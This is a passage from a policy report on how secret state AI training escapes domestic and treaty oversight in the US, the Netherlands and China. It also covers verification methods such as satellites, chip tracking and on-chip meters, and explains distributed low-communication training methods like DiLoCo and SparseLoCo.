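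China's constitution formally places the National People's Congress above both the cabinet and the Central Military Commission. The commission's chair is responsible to the congress, whose standing committee supervises the commission's work. But the constitution requires the cabinet to report on its work to the congress and does not require this of the commission. There is no public record of the congress questioning the military about an AI system, and China has no opposition parties, independent courts or free newspapers to press it to do so.

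Supervision inside the armed forces can be severe. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department invited tips about corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, lost his post as defence minister three months later, and the party expelled him in 2024. The investigators were looking for bribes and rigged bids. Such an investigation might expose an AI contract that a supplier won dishonestly, but the investigators would have no reason to check whether the model was safe, and their findings on secret programmes stay secret.

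## Why governments exempt themselves and what oversight remains

In countries with independent courts and legislatures, a government has to defend its national security exemptions in public. Governments usually argue that disclosure would help adversaries, that civilian regulators lack the clearances and skills to use the information, that delay leads to deaths, and that the security services already have their own overseers. The first three arguments are reasons to keep reports secret and short, but not to exempt agencies from reporting altogether. The fourth is weaker because those overseers do not reliably hear about training runs.

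### Disclosure

A notice giving the size, date and place of a training run would show an adversary how much computing power an agency can devote to training and roughly when to expect a new model. Civilian departments are also vulnerable to hacking. In mid-2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into the commerce secretary's email, a few months before President Biden assigned the Commerce Department to collect reports on AI training.

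Critics answer that an exemption hides a programme from the rest of the government as well as from the enemy, and that the people who benefit from the secrecy decide what counts as national security. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* cites Hungary, which criminalised participation in Pride events and used facial recognition on protesters. Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption in the EU AI Act, but the article argues that it easily could. In a legal opinion for ECNL, law professor Douwe Korff argued that exemptions must be proportionate, which rules out a blanket exemption.

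Defenders of the exemptions reply that judging whether a programme is proportionate requires someone to read about it, and every extra reader could leak it. But about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel already work across the 18 American intelligence agencies, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). A dozen cleared officials at a regulator would add very little to the risk of a leak.

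### Clearance and competence

The claim about clearances is weak for the US Commerce Department, whose export-control office already employs cleared staff, but it may hold for other departments. The intelligence community's inspector general is evaluating whether departments outside the community can access and protect classified information and oversee intelligence activities.

The security side also has problems with competence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

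These findings concern the Pentagon at large and may not apply to the NSA, which employs some of the government's best technical staff. A civilian would also struggle to judge how a model will behave in a submarine. But a regulator needs no military knowledge to record how many FLOP a training run used, who holds the weights, and whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities.

### Delay

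In NSPM-11, President Trump told the national security agencies to speed up AI adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). If soldiers could use a better system for spotting incoming drones, every month that paperwork delays it might mean more deaths.

This is a good argument against requiring a licence but a much weaker one against requiring a notice, because an agency can train while the regulator reads the notice. Haste can also kill people. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. NSPM-11 itself requires rigorous testing, as Klare points out, so its drafters accepted that some delay is worthwhile.

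The best reply is that a notice usually leads to questions from the regulator, and the engineers who answer them are the people building the system. A statute could limit this burden by fixing the contents of the notice and the number of follow-up questions.

### A classified report to a cleared civilian body

These objections point to a rule between full reporting and full exemption. An agency that started a training run above a compute threshold would send a classified report to a small, cleared civilian body. The report would give the expected FLOP, the dates, the site and who will hold the weights, and the agency would add safety test results later. The body could ask questions and take its concerns to the president and the legislature's intelligence committees, but could not halt the run.

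The United States already does something similar with nuclear weapons. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent civilian agency whose staff hold security clearances and inspect the Energy Department's weapons sites. The board does not license the sites, but the energy secretary must formally accept or reject its recommendations.

No published proposal appears to apply this approach to AI that agencies train. The closest is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which concerns companies' models under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the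 final decision. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the companies they would assess. They would be less independent in judging a model trained by the Pentagon, which sponsors several of them.

A president can also stop a civilian oversight body from acting by dismissing its members. An article on Brewminate suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, as a model for overseeing national security AI. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum. A body that also sent its reports directly to Congress would be harder to silence.

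The proposal would answer the objections about secrecy and delay fairly well. Its main weakness is enforcement, since only the president or Congress could enforce the rule against an agency that did not report. Whether the extra body is worth having depends on how much existing overseers already learn.

### What can reach an American programme

Inspectors general are auditors and investigators who work inside a department but report to Congress as well as to its head. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026) notes that the law entitles the Pentagon's inspector general to access personnel and records. The inspector general could use that access to examine a training run, but no one is required to announce one. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them, and the defence secretary can block an inquiry on national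 security grounds if Congress receives an explanation.

The law gives the intelligence community's inspector general "direct access" to information at any level of classification, but the office reported "substantive delays" in access between October 2025 and March 2026. It has no technical connection to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so it often has to request them from units that the subjects of an inquiry may run. The office also depends on the president's tolerance. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later held the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

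Congress has the strongest oversight powers. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep its two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant anticipated activities. A very large training run probably qualifies, but the agency decides that first. The Pentagon must normally notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme, the most tightly restricted kind of secret project. If the run is part of an existing programme, it may appear only as a line in a budget request for computing.

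Congress can also refuse to fund a programme. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The project was still in development, so the case shows that legislators can stop a programme before anyone uses it. Journalists later reported that parts of the project continued under other names in the classified budget.

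Legislators have recently asked for rules on AI, mostly about how it is used. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a required policy on security and governance for all AI systems "used within DOD". The intelligence community's inspector general says its earlier work with Congress led to several AI provisions in the 2026 intelligence act. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*, Executive Order 14409 does not require an unclassified summary for Congress of how the NSA assesses companies' models.

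The Pentagon's testing rules apply to weapons and other equipment. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review certain designs before formal development and again before deployment. NSPM-11 ordered a revision of the directive, so the details may have changed. The office that oversees operational testing must also report on a major weapon before full production can begin. Either rule can delay a weapon that contains a trained model. Neither would normally apply to the training of a general-purpose model that analysts use to write summaries, because that model is not a weapon.

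In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. GAO warned that if the shortage continued, the office would struggle to oversee tests of whether weapons work as they should.

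Whistleblowers can reveal a training run that nobody else has reported. An intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. The intelligence community's hotline handled 1,177 contacts in the six months to March 2026, including 318 complaints and seven submissions under the urgent-concern procedure.

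The law covers serious problems and violations in intelligence activities but excludes differences of opinion about policy. An engineer's report of stolen weights would easily qualify, but a complaint that a lawful training run was reckless might not. The director can also obstruct complaints. In 2019, on the Justice Department's advice, the acting director withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Congress obtained it only after the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

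### The Netherlands

Dutch overseers have fewer people to watch and stronger powers over data. A 2017 law governs the country's general and military intelligence services. Before either service can hack a target or tap a cable, the responsible minister must approve the operation, and a three-member board called the TIB must then confirm that the approval is lawful.

A second body, the CTIVD, reviews what the services do with their data and has direct access to their systems. The 2017 law makes the services responsible for the quality of their data processing, including their algorithms and models, so the CTIVD could ask how they trained a model. But neither body is notified when training starts, so the TIB would know about the data collection but might not learn of a model the service later trained on that data.

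The CTIVD can make binding decisions on complaints. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the two services to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. The order shows that a Dutch overseer can remove training material, but it did not address whether a service would also have to destroy a model already trained on such data.

A Dutch parliamentary committee of party leaders receives secret briefings, but its members cannot discuss them publicly, and ministers largely decide what to raise. The armed forces outside the military intelligence service answer to ministers, parliament and the national audit office, but not to the intelligence oversight bodies, the TIB and the CTIVD. The army would therefore face less specialised scrutiny for training a logistics model than military intelligence would for training a model on intercepted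 calls.

| Overseer | Hears of training | Hears of use | Can stop something |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | If they ask or someone complains | If they ask or someone complains | No, they recommend |
| US congressional committees | If an agency judges it significant, or through a new secret programme or the budget | Usually, though not in detail | Yes, by law or by refusing money |
| Pentagon weapons reviews and tests | Only as part of a weapon's development | Yes, for weapons | Yes, they can delay a weapon |
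| US whistleblowers | If they work on it | If they work on it | No, they alert others |
| Dutch TIB | No, only of some data collection | Of some methods | Yes, it can refuse the collection |
| Dutch CTIVD | If it asks | If it asks | Yes, in some cases |
| Dutch parliamentary committee | If ministers raise it | If ministers raise it | Not by itself |

### Audits of military and intelligence AI

The Pentagon's inspector general came closest to examining training in public when it planned to evaluate how the department's central AI office acquired and developed AI, as well as the office's policy work. The auditors found the policy work so far behind that they examined nothing else, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). The AI office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft two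 years later, and officials were unsure who was responsible for what. The inspector general said it would consider evaluating acquisition and development later.

The audit did have some effect. By the time the AI office answered the draft findings, it had an approved implementation plan for its strategy. In June 2026 the inspector general opened a follow-up on recommendations from five earlier evaluations, two of them classified. Judging by their titles, none of the five appears to have examined how the department trains models.

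One of the classified evaluations concerned Maven, which uses AI to find objects and people in satellite and aircraft images. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists the report as having no redacted version, but the main finding is public because the inspector general of the NGA, the mapping and imagery agency that runs much of Maven, published a summary. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency had made significant progress in using Maven but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. The auditors recommended creating one, with milestones and a maintenance plan. Outsiders know less about an evaluation of AI at the NSA. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021) described a study of AI in signals intelligence, but the finished report is classified,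 according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Congress required a similar audit of the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that both were in the early stages of adopting AI, and noted that the FBI had an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of uses. Another Pentagon audit, described by MeriTalk, found that controls were missing on Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 systems.

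Auditors have checked policies, staffing, data platforms and finished tools, and agencies have acted on some of the findings. No published finding covers the size or safety of a training run. The agencies may do little AI training of their own, or any findings about it may be secret.

The law professor Ashley Deeks calls national security AI a double black box, because secrecy hides the programme from outsiders and the model's reasoning is opaque even to insiders. According to Lawfare's review of her book, she thinks Congress, the courts, government lawyers and inspectors general will find it increasingly difficult to act as checks. In Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, she adds that AI shifts power from agency lawyers to engineers. If so, overseers will need both clearances and people who can test a model. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues for relying heavily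 on the traditional overseers and finding alternatives as well.

### An earlier case from surveillance

The NSA's searches of Americans' communications show what a stronger overseer can do. Under a foreign surveillance law, the agency was collecting internet messages that merely mentioned a foreign target, as well as messages to and from one. From 2011 its rules barred analysts from searching this material for particular Americans, but internal reviews, including one by the inspector general, found that analysts had done so. In October 2016 the government reported the violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that must approve the programme each year. The court put off its renewal decision, and in spring 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

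Internal reviewers found the breach, and a court that had to make a yearly decision gave the agency a reason to fix it, but the repair was incomplete. *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report* (Dissent, 2018) notes that the inspector general's first unclassified report to Congress still described improper searches of data about Americans. No court makes a comparable yearly decision about an agency's AI training, so an inspector general who found a problem there would have to rely on Congress or the agency's head.

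### Reactions to NSPM-11

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC says NSPM-11 puts nothing comparable in place of the Biden framework, which banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. It also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the law protects noncitizens in the United States too.

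Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, are less critical. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and approves of holding commanders responsible for how their units use AI, but he questions whether the administration will respect the checks that make such accountability work. The other expert, Nguyen, stresses that the Biden approach sent models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary testing, while NSPM-11 brings testing inside the security agencies. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the assurance rules into law, and to fund independent evaluation.

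Horowitz and EPIC differ partly because Horowitz compares principles and EPIC compares procedures. The principles are similar to those of the Biden memorandum, but the published procedures that gave them force are gone. The procedures matter more for oversight because an inspector general can more easily check whether an office completed a required risk assessment than whether a commander felt accountable. But most of the procedures that EPIC says are gone covered the use of AI, so restoring them would give overseers little information about training.

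### Which phrase is accurate

Secret state AI training is still subject to some domestic oversight in the United States and the Netherlands. Cleared officials can demand a programme's records, American legislators can end its funding, and Dutch overseers can block the collection of some of its data. The phrase "outside domestic oversight" fits China better, where no body independent of the party leadership can question the military. It also fits the early months of a training run in any of these countries if nobody has to report the run. A 90-day run could start and finish between two of an American inspector general's half-yearly reports.

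In all three countries, "outside civilian reporting rules" accurately describes an agency that trains a model on its own machines and keeps it. The phrase is less accurate for contractors, who may still have to file reports under European or state law. It also allows that a legislative committee may know about the training run, which "outside domestic oversight" wrongly rules out.

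## Agreements between states: what they exempt and how they could be checked

A treaty binds the whole state, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and a government cannot use its own law to justify breaking one. States could therefore use a treaty to cover the training programmes that their domestic laws leave out, but so far they have not. The first binding treaty on AI exempts national security and defence, and the latest international declaration does not mention them. Texts that would bind military programmes exist only as proposals.

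### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain.

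Article 3 of the text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in its treaty series, starts broadly. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, so a ministry and its contractor are both inside. It also covers the whole "lifecycle" of an AI system, which includes building and fine-tuning models, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with it. Three later paragraphs of the article then remove most state training programmes:

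- **National security:** a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.
- **Research and development:** the convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
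- **Defence:** "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

The national security exemption is conditional and optional, so a government may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. The defence exemption has no conditions. The drafters say they took its wording from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. The exemption is therefore weak evidence of what governments think about military AI in particular. The drafters add that international law still applies to military AI.

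The explanatory report narrows the national security paragraph in two ways, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. First, activities that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and, where other human rights treaties apply, must be necessary and proportionate. Second, the convention still covers ordinary police work and any use of a dual-use system for purposes other than national security. If an intelligence agency lent its model to the tax office, the convention would apply to that use and, in principle, to the agency's design and development of the system.

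The obligations in the Council of Europe's own summary include risk assessments, documentation and remedies for affected people. They don't include a compute threshold or a duty to give notice of training, so no one would learn of a training run through them.

During the negotiations, ECNL (2023) opposed a blanket exemption. It pointed out that human rights treaties already let governments restrict rights for national security if the restrictions are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The negotiators kept the exemption but wrote some of those conditions into it. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, later called the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious doubts about enforcement (quoted in SecurityWeek).

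The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel but not China. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified it, in May 2026. The EU will implement the convention mainly through the AI Act, according to an EU text reproduced by EU Monitor. Article 2(3) of that Act also excludes defence and national security.

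### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In English, the Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list of signatories has nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States and China are not on it.

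The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish the "non-sensitive" findings and share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration is a diplomatic statement with no penalties, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained about its lack of enforcement power.

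The text does not mention armed forces, intelligence agencies or models that governments build. A government that trains such a model is a developer in the ordinary sense, but that is weak grounds for applying the shutdown promise to the French defence ministry. Governments made their specific promises, such as clarifying liability and protecting whistleblowers, as "policy makers". Everyone promises to follow the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so a state whose standards leave out defence could comply without changing anything.

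The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration is voluntary. It asks armed forces to test their AI systems and review their legality, but not to tell other states what they are training.

### A draft that would bind the state itself

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written a treaty with no such gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that one H100-class chip does about 3.1 x 10^21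 FLOP in 90 days.

| Rule in the draft | Limit | Chips that reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 FLOP | 320 |
| Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | 32 |
| Advance report, approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 FLOP | 3 |

States would also have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, including its location and chip serial numbers, and keep it in a facility open to inspection. The drafters calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP under more optimistic assumptions about chip speed.

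The draft treats a defence ministry much like a company. Each state promises not to conduct forbidden runs itself, and the duty to report covers training by "the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". The technical body may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its head considers safe, but the list does not mention military work. An agency would break the treaty if it retrained Llama 3.1 on 100 billion word fragments, because the run takes about 2.4 x 10^23 FLOP. This is the earlier example of a run too small for any European or American threshold.

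Armed forces would have to give a rival a degree of access they have never given one before. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Because some of the data is expected to be classified, access would be supervised and logged, and inspectors could not take data away. A Chinese official could still veto such a run if the US Army wanted to train a model on intelligence reports.

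Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They include state programmes because a secret project inside a member state is one of the two main ways the agreement could fail. The other is a country that never joins. This follows from their aim, because if one superintelligent system anywhere could kill everyone, an exempt laboratory is as dangerous as an unregulated one. Readers who doubt that premise have much less reason to accept inspectors.

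A less demanding agreement would require notice but set no cap. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China declaring in advance every training run above a set size, so that neither takes the other by surprise. He thinks this plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

### The submarine clause in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear law has a precedent for exempting military work inside a treaty while still counting it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. The treaty forbids explosives but not every military use, so a navy may put a reactor in a submarine. Since inspectors cannot follow fuel into a warship, paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement lets a state take the material out of inspection,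 on these terms:

- The state tells the agency about the activity and declares that it will not use the material for weapons or break any earlier promise of peaceful use.
- The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop.
- The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.
- Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

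The agency agrees only to these procedures. It does not approve the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

No state had used the clause when Australia opened talks with the agency in 2023 about the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to acquire with American and British help. Critics fear that using it would set a precedent for keeping weapons-grade uranium away from inspectors for decades. Australia replies that the reactors will arrive as sealed units and that it would have to wreck one to remove the fuel.

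An AI treaty could copy the clause. For example, a state could declare that it was withdrawing 3,200 chips from the ordinary rules for 90 days, enough for about 10^25 FLOP, for a military purpose that the treaty allowed. The ordinary rules would apply again if the state gave the model to a civilian ministry. A treaty verifier would learn the size and dates of the training run but not its specific purpose. American and European civilian regulators now learn less than that about an agency's own training.

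This would suit the agreement Daley describes, whose purpose is to avoid surprise, but it would defeat the purpose of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. A state would need to take further steps, which inspectors might notice, to turn a submarine's uranium into a bomb, whereas a model trained above the cap is already what the draft forbids, whoever trained it. Agencies can also copy a model's weights in minutes, which they cannot do with uranium.

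The clause also applies only to states without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the military programmes of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, uninspected. A closer model for them is the START I treaty of 1991, which shows that rivals can agree to share information they hide from their own public. Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

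### How a treaty verifier could check

A verifier can monitor a state from outside or with its cooperation. In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assess both approaches. They deliberately assume the worst, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

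They conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need large investments. They find that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain very hard to check, for political as well as technical reasons.

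| Method | Needs the inspected state's help | Can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | No | Large sites and their power supply | Small clusters, and what any cluster is doing |
| Declarations with inspections | Yes | Whether declared sites and runs match the evidence | Undeclared sites, and the exposure of secrets |
| Tracking of chips | Partly | Where chips went after the factory | Chips sold before tracking began, and small losses |
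| Meters on chips | Yes | How much computation a chip has done | Secure versions do not exist yet |

Satellites are best at finding the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips, so it would probably be visible. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200, which is in the doubtful range, and a run at the draft's own cap needs only about 320. Satellite images also don't show whether a site is training AI or doing other work. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that power use alone does not distinguish an AI run from a climate simulation.

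Declarations with inspections can settle that question at sites the state admits to having. In 1991 the IAEA learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site its inspectors regularly visited. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes a similar provision. But no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another state is politically risky.

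Inspectors could also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military projects, so someone checking the size of one training run could learn how fast the state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. They gave up on the full ban and signed a treaty that year that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Secret AI training is also hard to check without inspectors, so negotiators could easily leave it out of an agreement.

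Tracking chips is promising because few factories make them. A verifier could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. But a verifier that lost track of just 320 chips out of a million could miss a training run at the draft's cap.

If each chip had a meter that kept a trustworthy count of its operations, every lost chip would matter less. Nvidia's H100 has performance counters, but they were not built to stop a state from falsifying them. Ansari reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. He cites one estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years for enough chips to have them.

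The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposes that states install simple verification devices in data centres and build one jointly checked data centre to process the results. The software there would confirm that a run obeyed the rules without showing either side the code or the data. They designed this to protect military secrets, but nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a hostile state.

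### The missing civilian record

Most of these cooperative checks compare a state's declaration with earlier records. Under nuclear safeguards, each state must run a national accounting system for its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote rules so that private companies would comply. In the AI agreement Daley imagines, national law would likewise require laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records.

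When a state exempts its own AI programmes from domestic oversight, no file outside the security services shows a training run's date, size or site. Checks on companies are already weak. Ansari finds that European, American and British policies have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. For a secret state run, a civilian regulator lacks even a self-reported figure.

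The agency will still have job logs, purchase orders and electricity bills, and a cloud company will have counted chip-hours for billing. A verifier could learn a lot from these records if the state opened them. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to check how much weapons-grade uranium it had made. But enrichment also leaves physical traces that inspectors can measure. Training does not visibly change the chips, so examining them would not reveal that an agency had deleted a training log.

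The gap matters most for models that already exist when an agreement takes effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft applies a different cap to these models, so a verifier would have to know which military models they were. An agency might truthfully say that it trained a model a year earlier but be unable to prove it because no one else holds a dated notice.

A civilian regulator's file matters less for runs that start after a treaty takes effect, because the treaty can create its own reports. Under the draft, states report directly to the international body and need not involve a domestic regulator. A civilian file would be more useful in some countries than others. China's internet regulator answers to the same leadership as its armed forces, so American inspectors would give its records little weight. They would have more reason to trust an independent regulator's file,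 because an agency that wanted to mislead them would have had to mislead the regulator first.

A government could start building evidence now without revealing secrets. It could compute a cryptographic hash of each training run's log, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish only the code. Years later, inspectors could read the log and use the code to confirm that the log hadn't changed since the code was published. This wouldn't prove that the government had logged every run. No government is publicly known to do this.

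## How distributed training works and what it costs

The chip counts used so far, such as 32,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, assume that all the chips are at one site. In distributed training, large companies join their own data centres with fast fibre, while smaller groups pool machines over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" only for runs that one organisation coordinates, and "decentralised" for community runs with no central coordinator. Both kinds rely on the same techniques.

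### Why chips must exchange results

At each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight. In the simplest form of distributed training, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients, and each applies the same average to its copy. Without this averaging, each copy would learn only from its own data, and the copies would become different models.

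The amount of data that sites must exchange grows with the size of the model. A gradient for 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes per number, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If the sites exchange one every ten seconds, each needs a connection of about 160 gigabits per second. Over a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take more than seven hours. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

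If the sites exchange data only every hundred steps, they send the same 200 gigabytes once every 1,000 seconds. The connection then needs to carry only 1.6 gigabits per second, a hundred times less.

### Training alone for many steps

The simplest way for sites to communicate less often is local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting a model's weights using small random samples of data. In local SGD, each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, often written H. The sites then average their weights and start the next round from the average, so they send 1/H as much data as they would by communicating at every step.

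In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which improves on the averaging. At the end of each round, every site calculates how much each weight has changed, and the sites average these changes. They then use the average as a gradient to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds.

Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 1.10 at one site and 1.06 at another. Local SGD sets the shared weight to the average, 1.08. DiLoCo might move it further, perhaps to 1.10, if the weight also rose in previous rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiLoCo's method produces much better models than plain averaging.

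Later methods address other weaknesses:

- **Streaming DiLoCo** divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. The original DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so it still needs a fast connection for a short time or has to pause.
- **SparseLoCo** sends only the largest changes and rounds them heavily. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to its next update.
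- **Decoupled DiLoCo** lets each site carry on without waiting for the others. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, and a site that has been offline can rejoin later.

With the SparseLoCo settings used for the model Covenant-72B, each site sends one of every 64 weight changes, using two bits for its value and 12 for its position. In the 100-billion-weight example, this would reduce each site's update from 200 gigabytes to about 2.7 gigabytes.

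### What the averaging loses

The sites' copies drift apart because they learn from different data, and an average of several good copies is not always a good model. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. If two copies descend into neighbouring valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. *Model merging*, which combines separately trained models, has a similar problem. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) considers whether merging methods that reduce interference could help distributed training.

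Adding sites makes the loss worse. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model, but nobody has tested this at that scale. Letting copies train longer between exchanges seems to do less harm. In DiLoCo, copies trained for up to 500 steps at a time with only a small loss of quality.

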